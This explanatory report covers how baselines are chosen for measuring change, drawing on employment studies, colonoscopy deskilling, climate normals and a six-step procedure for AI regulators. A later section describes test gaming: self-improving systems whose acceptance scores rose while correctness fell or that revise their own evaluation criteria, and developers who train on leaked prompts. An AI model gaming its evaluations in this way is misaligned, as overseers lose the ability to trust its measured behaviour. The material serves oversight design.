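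The 19% gap is relative to the less exposed occupations, so it does not mean that 19% of the jobs disappeared. If employment in the less exposed occupations grew by 10%, employment in the exposed ones would have fallen by 11%, because 1.10 × 0.81 = 0.89.

Yale Budget Lab's *Evaluating the Impact of AI on the Labor Market* (2025) reached a more reassuring conclusion. It found that the mix of occupations was changing slightly faster than in the past, but that the faster change had begun before AI was widely used at work. It also found no relationship between exposure to AI and changes in employment or unemployment. The lab's data through March 2026 still showed no statistically significant fall in employment in the most exposed sectors, according to Particle.news' *AI Is Remaking Work, Not Erasing It*.

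The two sets of findings can be reconciled. If people aged 22 to 25 would normally hold 8% of the jobs in exposed occupations, a 19% shortfall among them would lower total employment there by only about 1.5%. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also found no economy-wide loss of jobs. It is harder to tell whether AI caused the shortfall among young workers.

### The starting month and the comparison group

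These invented employment figures show how the choice of reference affects the answer. Each group has 100 workers in November 2022.

| | January 2021 | November 2022 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Young workers in exposed jobs | 80 | 100 | 90 |
| Young workers in less exposed jobs | 95 | 100 | 108 |
| Older workers in exposed jobs | 97 | 100 | 104 |

The change for young workers in exposed jobs, relative to each possible comparison group, is then:

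| Comparison group | Since January 2021 | Since November 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| None | +13% | −10% |
| Young workers in less exposed jobs | −1% | −17% |
| Older workers in exposed jobs | +5% | −13% |

In this example, companies hired unusually many young programmers and support staff in 2021 and 2022. An economist who measures from November 2022 starts at the top of that boom, so part of the fall may be a return to normal. Starting in January 2021 instead would include both the gains from the boom and any losses from AI, which nearly cancel out. Both dates are defensible, so a careful study would report results from several start dates. A return to normal should eventually stop, so it is a less convincing explanation the longer the decline lasts. The real gap kept widening until mid-2026, which weakens this explanation but doesn't rule it out.

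Neither comparison group is perfect. Young people who can't find work as programmers may take less exposed jobs, which would make the gap look larger. If each group starts with 100 workers and 5 move from the exposed jobs to the others, exposed employment has fallen by 5%, but the relative gap is

95 / 105 − 1 = −9.5%.

Older workers face the same industry downturns as younger workers in the same occupations. SIEPR, Stanford University's institute for economic policy research, notes that employment of older software developers and customer service representatives stayed fairly stable or grew while employment of the youngest fell. A general slump in those occupations is therefore unlikely to explain the decline. But AI might also raise demand for experienced workers by making them more productive, in which case they are not an unaffected group either.

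Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market* describes this kind of research as inconclusive so far. Most studies compare trends in whole occupations or industries instead of the skills and tasks within them. Programmers differ from care workers in many ways besides exposure to AI, and any of these differences could have affected hiring after 2022.

### Interest rates and timing

Rising interest rates are the main rival explanation. The US Federal Reserve began raising rates in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT came out, and took them from near zero to above 5% by mid-2023. Technology companies that depend on investors' money had reason to cut back, and the easiest way to shrink is to stop hiring beginners. Any comparison of 2022 with 2024 therefore reflects the effects of both higher rates and the spread of AI.

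Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing*, reply that interest rates affect overall employment but, on existing evidence, do not explain well why entry-level hiring fell so disproportionately. Their 2025 analysis also controlled for shocks to whole firms. This control would remove the effect of higher rates if a company responded by hiring fewer people in every role, but not if it mainly cut projects that employed young programmers.

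The timing also raises doubts about the AI explanation. SIEPR reports that other researchers have found similar effects on young exposed workers in the US and the UK, beginning in 2022. ChatGPT was available for only the last month of that year, so any earlier decline must have had another cause. The later data are better evidence for an effect of AI, because the gap widened between August 2025 and mid-2026 even though the Federal Reserve had begun cutting interest rates in September 2024. However, rate changes can take a long time to affect hiring.

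US technology firms announced 81,747 layoffs in the first quarter of 2026 and cited AI for nearly half of them, according to Particle.news. But some analysts think companies use automation as an excuse, so the companies' explanations are not conclusive evidence that AI caused the layoffs.

The evidence for a gap among young workers is stronger than the evidence about its cause. AI probably accounts for more of the recent widening than of the first fall in 2022, but nobody has cleanly separated its effect from those of the hiring boom and interest rates.

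### Unassisted colonoscopies in Poland

Doctors use colonoscopy to find and remove adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. The adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one, and patients of doctors with higher rates are less likely to develop cancer later. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied how this rate changed at four Polish centres that installed detection software in late 2021.

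The centres were taking part in a trial, so the software was on some days and off on others. This let the researchers compare unassisted examinations from the three months before the software arrived with unassisted ones from the three months after. They left out the first 100 examinations at each centre after its arrival, to let doctors get used to the software. The 19 doctors had an average of almost 28 years' experience, and each had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

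| Examinations | Number | Adenoma detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| Unassisted, before AI | 795 | 28.4% |
| Unassisted, after AI arrived | 648 | 22.4% |
| With AI | 734 | 25.3% |

The unassisted rate fell by 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). After adjustment for patients' age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were 31% lower than before (odds ratio 0.69). Budzyń and colleagues suggest that doctors who get used to the software become less attentive without it.

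The table also shows that the software can appear to help or harm detection depending on the reference chosen. Detection with AI was 2.9 points higher than in unassisted examinations in the same months, but 3.1 points lower than in the period before AI, although the second difference could be due to chance. Randomised trials usually make the first comparison. Budzyń and colleagues point out that if exposure to AI makes doctors worse at working without it, part of the benefit measured in those trials may come from a decline in the control group.

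However, AI was not the only change that winter. Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme on 1 January 2022, which let the centres take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382, so the doctors were busier and may have seen different kinds of patients. The reason for the examination was unknown for 35% of the unassisted patients before the change and 40% after it, which limits how well any adjustment can work. The researchers also had no data on how long doctors spent looking.

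Chance may have exaggerated the fall. The two centres that started with the highest rates, 29.4% and 39.7%, had the largest declines, as one would expect if their first results had been unusually high. Detection of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, did not change, although there were too few to rule out a modest loss. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, warned against concluding that AI alone had caused the decline. Budzyń and colleagues call their study hypothesis-generating.

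### Attempts to find the same effect elsewhere

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The study measured the share of examinations in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres. Such polyps are easier to record than adenomas because they need no laboratory test.

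| | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Inexperienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group was significantly worse after the software was removed than before it arrived. For experienced doctors, the 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio ran from 0.76 to 1.12. That excludes a loss as large as the Polish estimate of 0.69, but the lower end would still mean a fall from 28.3% to about 23%. The result for inexperienced doctors is harder to interpret because they were still learning during the study, so improvement could have hidden some loss, and because three of the seven performed 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase.

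The Norwegian trial tested doctors after they had stopped using AI, whereas doctors in Poland were switching between assisted and unassisted work, so the trial was not a direct replication. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that both results could be right if the loss fades once doctors stop using the software. That would reassure a clinic that gives up AI, but not one whose software fails while its doctors are relying on it.

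A Japanese study came closer to the Polish situation because only some examination rooms used AI. According to *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026), it followed 53 doctors through 4,712 colonoscopies over three years. In unassisted examinations, doctors who already had high detection rates continued to improve, while those with low rates showed no significant change. As in Norway, ordinary learning over the study period could have offset a loss of skill.

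The review *Augmentation or erosion* found direct evidence of deskilling from medical AI in only one study, the Polish one. That study was short and had serious confounders, so it suggests only that doctors may lose skill while they are using AI, and a lasting loss remains unproven.

### What last year's figures would miss

Suppose the Polish decline was real and permanent. A hospital that compared 2022 with 2021 might notice the drop from 28.4% to 22.4%. But in 2023 the previous year's figure would already be 22.4%, so the comparison would show no change. If the hospital had not made the comparison in the first year, it would never find the loss by comparing each year with the one before.

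A gradual loss would be even harder to see, especially if the hospital recorded only its overall detection rate. In this invented example, doctors' unassisted rate falls by 1 point a year, while their rate with AI stays at 30%.

| Year | Unassisted rate | Share of examinations with AI | Overall rate | Change from last year (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 28% | 0% | 28.0% | n/a |
| 1 | 27% | 50% | 28.5% | +0.5 |
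| 2 | 26% | 80% | 29.2% | +0.7 |
| 3 | 25% | 90% | 29.5% | +0.3 |
| 4 | 24% | 100% | 30.0% | +0.5 |

The hospital reports an improvement every year. By year 4 its doctors have lost 4 points of unassisted skill, but the hospital can't measure the loss because every examination is now assisted. Comparing the overall rate with a fixed reference would not reveal the loss either, because that rate is 2 points higher than at the start.

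In a letter about the Polish study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) recommend that hospitals audit performance with and without AI as separate indicators. They do not consider every loss of unassisted skill harmful, since doctors may use the attention they save for other parts of the examination. But they want hospitals to schedule routine work or simulations with AI turned off, to preserve the skills needed when the software is missing or wrong.

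Small samples limit what such an audit can detect. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 28.4% to 22.4%, a hospital needs about 820 unassisted examinations in each period. To detect a fall from 28% to 27%, it needs about 31,000. Each Polish centre had only about 200 in the period before AI. A single hospital is therefore unlikely to detect a 1-point loss from one year to the next, but several hospitals that pooled their results could detect the cumulative loss after a few years.

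### When there is no unexposed group left

These comparisons become harder as AI spreads. If almost nine in ten biomedical papers show signs of AI help, the rest are a poor guide to how scientists would write without it, because the scientists who wrote them differ from their peers and may have picked up chatbot phrases from what they read. Less exposed occupations will also start using AI, and if it reduces hiring there too, the gap between young workers in more and less exposed occupations will shrink even though the harm has spread. In medicine, using AI may change how doctors perform without it, so their unassisted work may not show how they would have performed if they had never used it.

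One solution is to record the reference before the technology arrives. This was easy for writing, because journals archive every abstract and researchers could later choose which words to count. Payroll records also go back before ChatGPT. The Polish centres had kept written descriptions of their examinations, so researchers could calculate the earlier detection rates after the centres installed the software. A hospital about to buy an AI tool can still get a reference, but only for skills that its records cover before the tool arrives.

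The other solution is regular unassisted testing. Turning off the software for real patients may mean missing growths, since AI raised detection by an average of 8.1 points across 20 randomised trials. Hospitals could avoid this by asking doctors to find growths in recorded colonoscopies, reusing the same set of recordings as an anchor. Doctors may concentrate harder in a test than in ordinary work, so their scores may overstate their usual performance. If no earlier result exists, the first test can serve as a reference for later ones but cannot show how much skill doctors had already lost.

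Unassisted testing is hardly possible for jobs, because nobody can turn off AI for part of the economy. Economists can compare firms or regions that adopt it at different times, but only until the late adopters catch up. After that, they have to rely on old records and an assumption about what would have happened without AI. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Canaries Dashboard* continues the record by tracking employment by age and exposure to AI.

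Extending an old trend is one such assumption, and it gets weaker every year. If a trend line is too steep by half a point a year, the expected value is 1 point too high after two years and 4 points too high after eight. The ONS avoids this build-up in its expected deaths by updating the trend, but the updated trend absorbs slow harm. A trend fixed in 2022 does not absorb it, but by 2030 that trend may be a poor guide to what a world without generative AI would have looked like. Researchers can show how much their result depends on the choice of trend by publishing it for several plausible trends, including a flat one.

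## How an oversight body can choose and maintain its reference points

Climate scientists keep two baselines because the past is becoming a poorer guide to the present. They use a recent one for planning and a stable one for measuring change. An oversight body for AI can do the same, but it also has to decide in advance how it will repeat its measurements and who may change the reference points.

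### Two baselines for one climate

A climate normal is an average of a measurement such as temperature or rainfall over at least 30 years. The World Meteorological Organization (WMO), a United Nations agency, sets the periods and explains its reasons in WMO (2017). Normals used to cover separate 30-year blocks, such as 1931–1960 and 1961–1990. Since 2015, the standard normal has been the latest 30-year period ending in a year that ends in 0, so countries update it every ten years. The current one covers 1991–2020. WMO also kept 1961–1990 as a fixed reference for assessing long-term climate change.

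The two periods have different uses. An energy company planning for next winter needs recent data, which best predict the weather to expect. A scientist measuring how far the climate has warmed needs a fixed benchmark. In a stable climate, one period could serve both purposes. With a fixed period, scientists also don't have to recalculate long series every ten years, and a year doesn't change from "above average" to "below average" when the baseline is updated. Standard normals would predict best if countries updated them every year, but the WMO considered that impractical for many countries.

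Meteorologists first recommended a 30-year period because they had only 30 years of data to summarise. Later work found that 10 to 12 years of data predict most averages about as well as 30 years do.

In Germany, the choice of baseline can decide whether a year counts as warm.

| Year | Average temperature | Compared with 1961–1990 | Compared with 1991–2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 9.2 °C | +0.9 °C | −0.1 °C |
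| 2025 | 10.0 °C | +1.8 °C | +0.7 °C |

The first row comes from *Klimastatusbericht 2021* and the second from *Jahrbuch 2025 des Deutschen Wetterdienstes*, both published by Germany's national weather service, Deutscher Wetterdienst. The year 2021 was the eleventh in a row above the 1961–1990 average, but it was slightly cooler than the 1991–2020 average. The two comparisons differ because the average temperature rose from 8.2 to 9.3 °C between the two periods, according to CEDIM, a disaster-research centre in Karlsruhe.

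Some weather services compare current temperatures with both a recent baseline and an older one. The Met Office's *Climate extremes are becoming the new ‘normal’ for the UK* reports that the decade 2016–2025 was 0.51 °C warmer than 1991–2020 and 1.33 °C warmer than 1961–1990. Stockholm University's *Revised definition of the climatological normal* notes that the international goal of limiting warming to 1.5 °C uses a third reference, 1850–1900.

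Before countries adopted the 1991–2020 normal, WMO's *Recueil par l'OMM des normales climatologiques standard pour la période 1991-2020* (2021) warned that fewer years might now count as "warmer than normal", which would not necessarily mean warming had slowed. It recommended that countries publish the date each product switched and state on every product which normal it uses. The 1961–1990 reference is to stay in use "in perpetuity" unless there are compelling scientific reasons to change it.

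A change of method can mislead readers as much as a change of baseline. Until early 2025, Germany's weather service, Deutscher Wetterdienst, used a straight line to describe the country's warming since 1881, which gave 1.9 °C. But a straight line implies a constant rate, and Germany had warmed about three times as fast in recent decades. The service now uses a curve that follows the acceleration, which gives 2.5 °C. Someone who compared an old report with a new one might think that Germany had suddenly warmed by 0.6 °C. The service explained the change and still offers the straight line on its website.

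### Where the earlier cases went wrong

Few of the cases in fisheries, medicine and AI had such a well-kept pair of references.

| Case | What moved | Reference that existed | What failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dogger Bank | Fish stocks and seabed life | Catch records and testimony from the 19th century | Officials used only the last ten years of data |
| Metal-on-metal hips | Device designs | Traditional hip replacements | The FDA required only similarity to earlier devices |
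| UK excess deaths | Size and age of the population | Age-adjusted death rates for each year | The five-year average lagged and inflated the excess |
| GPT-4o in April 2025 | The model | The previous version | OpenAI had no launch test for flattery |
| Investment audit of hosted models | The models on offer | One of the four original models | Providers withdrew the other three before a side-by-side test |
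| Chatbot Arena | Voters' standards | Frozen models on the site | Complaint rates made unchanged models look worse |
| METR's time horizons | Tasks and test software | 14 models with scores on both tests | The long-run trend line mixed the two tests |
| US crash reports | Reporting rules | Old reports, filtered by the new threshold | Raw counts from before and after June 2025 do not match |
| Polish colonoscopies | Possibly doctors' unassisted skill | Three months of examinations before AI | Workload and patients may have changed at the same time |

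The GPT-4o case shows that a regulator has to choose what to measure before it chooses a baseline.

### A procedure in six steps

1. **Name the harm and the decision.** A regulator looking for a broken update can compare this week with last week. One deciding whether users get worse advice than they did two years ago needs a reference from two years ago. If the question is whether the advice is safe enough, the regulator also needs an absolute limit.

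2. **Choose the reference and its date.** The date should come before the suspected cause and avoid unusual periods, such as a pandemic or a hiring boom. The regulator should choose it before anyone knows which date gives the more convenient answer. If the reference is a model, it should be one that will stay available. Several frozen models from different companies are safer than one, because the series can then survive a retirement.

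3. **Save what is needed to repeat the measurement.** For a chatbot, this means access to the old model, its instructions, filters and settings, the prompts, the grader and the original answers. WMO similarly asks countries to record where each station stood, how they calculated daily averages and what changed. It considers consistency more important than an ideal site. A thermometer at a lighthouse on a cliff breaks the siting rules, but if it has been there for 100 years it can still show how the temperature has changed.

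4. **Fix the limits and the response in advance.** One limit should show when a change is too large to be chance, and another when it is too large to accept. The regulator also needs a rule for unclear results. Lonkar keeps the old version in service when the evidence is inconclusive, but records the result separately from a clear failure.

5. **Report against both references.** Every figure should name its baseline and be accompanied by the raw value, so that readers can make their own comparison.

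6. **Say who may change the references, and on what grounds.** Otherwise the people responsible for a bad trend may be able to end it by choosing a new starting point.

### Replacing a reference with a bridge test

Even a carefully chosen reference may have to be replaced. For example, a weather station in a town might close in 1995 and a new one open at the nearby airport. WMO allows countries to join the two records if the sites are similar enough or the data can be adjusted, and prefers that both stations run side by side for a while. When the change is too great to join the records, it is better to declare a series break. Observers at many older stations estimated wind speed by eye, for instance, and their records are very difficult to merge with instrument readings.

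For AI agents, Lonkar's bridge test serves as the overlap. The operator runs both references on fresh tasks that nobody used to build or tune the new one. It switches only if the lower confidence bound on the score difference (new minus old) is at least −ρ, where ρ is the largest loss it will tolerate. A small test can block the switch even when it finds no loss, because it may have too few tasks to rule out a loss larger than ρ.

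Every bridge test also counts against the same error budget as the tests of ordinary updates, so an operator does not get a new budget by changing the reference.

If the working margin is 2 points and the operator replaces the reference three times with a tolerance of 1 point each, the total loss is at most

2 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 5 points.

The limit rises with every further replacement, but an oversight body could cap it by halving the tolerance each time, to 1, 0.5, 0.25 and so on. These tolerances add up to less than 2 points, so the total loss would stay below 4. However, each halving requires about four times as many test tasks.

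The bound is still theoretical, because Lonkar's simulation never changes the reference. It tests another part of the scheme, a correction for graders that overrate new versions. Each of 3,000 runs contained ten proposed updates. When the grader overrated them by 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1, a rule without the correction accepted at least one harmful update in 2,997 runs, while the rule with the correction accepted none.

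The correction failed when its data were unrepresentative. In a second simulation, the sample used to check the grader showed an error of 0.05 when the real error was 0.25, and harmful updates passed in all 3,000 runs. An oversight body could also underestimate its grader's error in a bridge test if it checks the grader on easy cases.

### Measuring on fixed dates or after each change

New York accepts a bias audit of hiring software for up to a year. *Auditing a Moving Target* argues that changes to the model should trigger new audits instead. If a provider replaces a model two months after an audit, employers could rely on the old model's audit for another ten months. A yearly audit of an unchanged model may also repeat work for little benefit.

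But a change can trigger an audit only if someone knows about it, so the same paper proposes requiring providers to announce changes and identify the exact version in every response. Until providers do so, regulators cannot rely on announcements alone.

Regular tests can catch silent changes, with some delay. If a silent change is equally likely at any time, the average wait until the next test is six months with yearly tests and six weeks with quarterly ones. Regular tests also catch problems that don't come from model updates, such as users learning to get around a filter.

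Relying on announced changes to trigger tests has another weakness, because a provider could split one large update into ten small ones that each seem too minor to test. A sensible compromise is to run a modest test against a fixed reference every quarter and a full audit whenever the provider announces a substantial change. The regulator should also keep a bridge test ready, since some providers promise little or no notice of changes.

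### Eight quarters of one measure

In this invented example, a regulator wants to know whether a popular chatbot is becoming more likely to endorse false claims. It will use the answer to decide whether the developer may keep releasing updates without extra review. The reference point is the version in service in the first quarter, which the provider still offers under a name that includes a date.

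The regulator writes 20,000 prompts in which a user states something false, such as a wrong date for a famous battle. It leaves out recent events because a frozen model's training data doesn't cover them. The model might agree with a false claim about this year's election for that reason alone, which would make newer versions look better than they are. The regulator tests recent claims separately, with a rolling baseline.

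In quarter 1 the chatbot endorses 10% of the false claims. The standard error of the difference between two models with rates near 10% is about

√(2 × 0.10 × 0.90 / 20,000) = 0.3 points.

The regulator sets two limits. If the chatbot's rate is more than 0.9 points (three standard errors) above the reference, the developer has to explain why. If it is more than 2 points above, the developer has to correct the problem before its next release.

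The rate then rises by 0.4 points a quarter. In quarter 4, the provider announces that it will shut down the original version at the end of quarter 5.

The provider sees every prompt its chatbot answers, so the regulator expects to replace some of them. The original version's saved answers cover only the old prompts, so the regulator needs another working reference for the new ones.

The obvious candidate is the chatbot's current version, but it endorses 11.6% of the claims. That is 1.6 points more than the original, so it fails a bridge test with a tolerance of 1 point. An open model whose weights the regulator can store endorses 10.4%. Allowing for chance, the difference could be as large as

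0.4 + 1.645 × 0.3 = 0.9 points

at the upper end of a one-sided 95% confidence interval. The open model passes and becomes the reference from quarter 6.

| Quarter | False claims endorsed | Change from last quarter (points) | Above the average of the last four quarters | Above the reference in use | Above the original version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0% | n/a | n/a | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 2 | 10.4% | +0.4 | n/a | 0.4 | 0.4 |
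| 3 | 10.8% | +0.4 | n/a | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 4 | 11.2% | +0.4 | n/a | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| 5 | 11.6% | +0.4 | 1.0 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| 6 | 12.0% | +0.4 | 1.0 | 1.6 | 2.0 |
| 7 | 12.4% | +0.4 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 2.4 |
| 8 | 12.8% | +0.4 | 1.0 | 2.4 | 2.8 |

From quarter 6, the last column adds the 0.4 points from the bridge test to the gap from the new reference. The developer has to explain the rise in quarter 4 and correct it in quarter 7. If the regulator had ignored the 0.4 points, the gap in quarter 7 would have been exactly 2.0, and the developer would not have had to act for another quarter.

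The other comparisons are less useful. Under steady drift, the gap from a rolling average stays constant. Here the gap from the four-quarter average stays at 1.0 points, so it would prompt an explanation but never a correction. If the regulator had skipped the bridge test and adopted the current version in quarter 5, the gap in quarter 8 would have been only 1.2 points.

In its report for quarter 8, the regulator would state that the chatbot endorsed 12.8% of false claims, 0.4 percentage points more than in the previous quarter and about 2.8 points more than the original version did. The 2.8-point difference has a standard error of about 0.4 points instead of 0.3, because the bridge test adds its own error.

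### What official guidance covers

Official guidance on monitoring AI has so far given regulators little help with these choices. *Challenges to the monitoring of deployed AI systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), draws on three practitioner workshops and a literature review to list gaps, barriers and open questions for further research. It quotes practitioners' repeated calls for guidance on monitoring methods, which suggests that many of them still lacked it in early 2026.

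The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to write a monitoring plan and check that their systems continue to comply with the law. A system could get steadily worse and still comply, so a provider that checks only for compliance may not notice the decline. The original law, reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Chapter IX*, required the European Commission to adopt detailed rules with a template for these plans by 2 February 2026. The amended text, in the Commission's *Article 72*, calls for guidance with a template by 2 September 2027.

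The rules for high-risk systems will not apply before December 2027, so companies may have only three months between the template and their new duties. A company that waits for the template before recording anything could lose its chance to measure how people worked before they had the software.

The UK AI Security Institute's Inspect testing software helps with repeat measurements. Organisations that use the same software can repeat each other's tests more easily, but they still have to agree on a reference point.

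The FDA's guidance on medical software currently recommends comparing each update with both the original version and the last modified version.

### Paying for repeated measurement

The chatbot example needs two sets of 20,000 answers each quarter and one extra set for the bridge test, for a total of 340,000 answers over two years. That is manageable, since the investment audit in *Auditing a Moving Target* used 248,400 requests. Checking the grader against human judgments would probably cost more than generating the answers.

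Formal guarantees require many more observations. In one example, Lonkar calculates that if the true result is 10 percentage points better than the pass mark, the first test needs 84,564 observations for each measure. The hundredth needs 231,929, because later tests get a smaller share of the error budget. Four-fifths of these observations are used to check the grader. If the true result were only 1 point better, each test would need 100 times as many observations, or more than 8 million for the first.

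Lonkar's formulas assume the worst possible variation in the scores, so less cautious methods need far fewer observations. The chatbot example uses such a method and also assumes that the grader is accurate. A regulator can reasonably accept these assumptions, but then it cannot claim Lonkar's guarantee for the whole series of tests.

Meteorologists save effort by keeping the list of required measures short. The WMO asks countries to report eight principal measures wherever they have the data, including rainfall, temperature and hours of sunshine, and treats the rest as less essential. Even so, the 1991–2020 update took two years and involved more than 140 countries, according to Meteorological Technology International's *WMO releases global update of climate data sets*. An AI regulator could likewise keep a few measures for decades and change the others as new harms appear.

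### When developers know the reference

A developer that knows how a regulator will test its model can improve the score without reducing the harm. Pu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models*, cite research on self-improving systems in which the scores used to accept updates rose while correctness on outside checks fell. They also warn that if such a system can revise the criteria used to judge it, a higher score may only reflect a change in what the test measures.

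Keeping the evaluator fixed prevents that change but does not remove the evaluator's existing faults. If an evaluator mistakes confident answers for true ones, repeated selection will favour confident models. Gong and colleagues call this problem selection distortion. The regulator therefore needs an occasional check by people or by a second evaluator that the developer has never used.

Keeping the prompts secret helps, but a hosted chatbot's provider receives them during the test. The regulator can check for leaks by holding back a reserve of similar prompts. Suppose the chatbot endorses 10% of the false claims in the used prompts but 14% in the reserve, while the frozen reference endorses 10% of both. The reference does no worse on the reserve, so the chatbot has probably been trained on the used prompts.

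Test results can also leak useful information. Lonkar recommends logging who sees them, because once a developer has used them to adjust a model, the same tasks no longer provide independent evidence about that model. The regulator could publish overall scores and withhold the answers to individual prompts.

A developer might also try to influence the reference. If it knows the version in service on 1 January will become the baseline, it could postpone a safety improvement until 2 January and look better for years. The regulator can prevent this by choosing a date that has already passed or averaging several earlier versions.

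### Who may rebase

Governments and companies have a reason to want a new baseline when the old one makes them look bad. A minister who had promised to halt a harmful trend could appear to keep the promise by moving the starting date. Climate records show how much a new baseline can change the picture, since 2021 was a warm year in Germany compared with the older climate average but a slightly cool one compared with the newer average.

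Pressure to rebase can also be reasonable, such as when a developer has permanently changed its product for good reasons or an old test covers something that nobody uses any more. A rolling baseline handles most of these cases, so a regulator that already publishes one has less reason to replace its fixed reference.

Lonkar gives the jobs of proposing changes, measuring them, and deciding which risks are acceptable to three separate groups. For a public body, this means neither the developer nor the official whose record depends on the trend should control the reference. A statistics office or an independent panel could set the reference and publish its reasons, as WMO's member countries did when they changed the climate normals in 2015.

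The oversight body should also write down the permitted reasons for changing a reference point before anyone asks for a change. The loss of a model, a leaked test and a new legal definition are good reasons. A large gap between current results and the reference is not a good reason, because the reference is meant to reveal such gaps. The health-service rules for control charts would let a hospital adopt permanently longer waits as its new baseline, so an AI regulator should allow rebasing after a deterioration only if the old series continues alongside the new one.

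A regulator could also refuse to change any reference while a developer still has to explain or correct a rise. In the chatbot example, this rule would have delayed the quarter 5 switch if the developer had not yet explained the rise reported in quarter 4. But the provider was about to shut the old model down, so the rule would need an exception for references that will soon disappear. In such cases, the regulator would run the bridge test, adopt the new reference and keep the developer's case open on the old scale.
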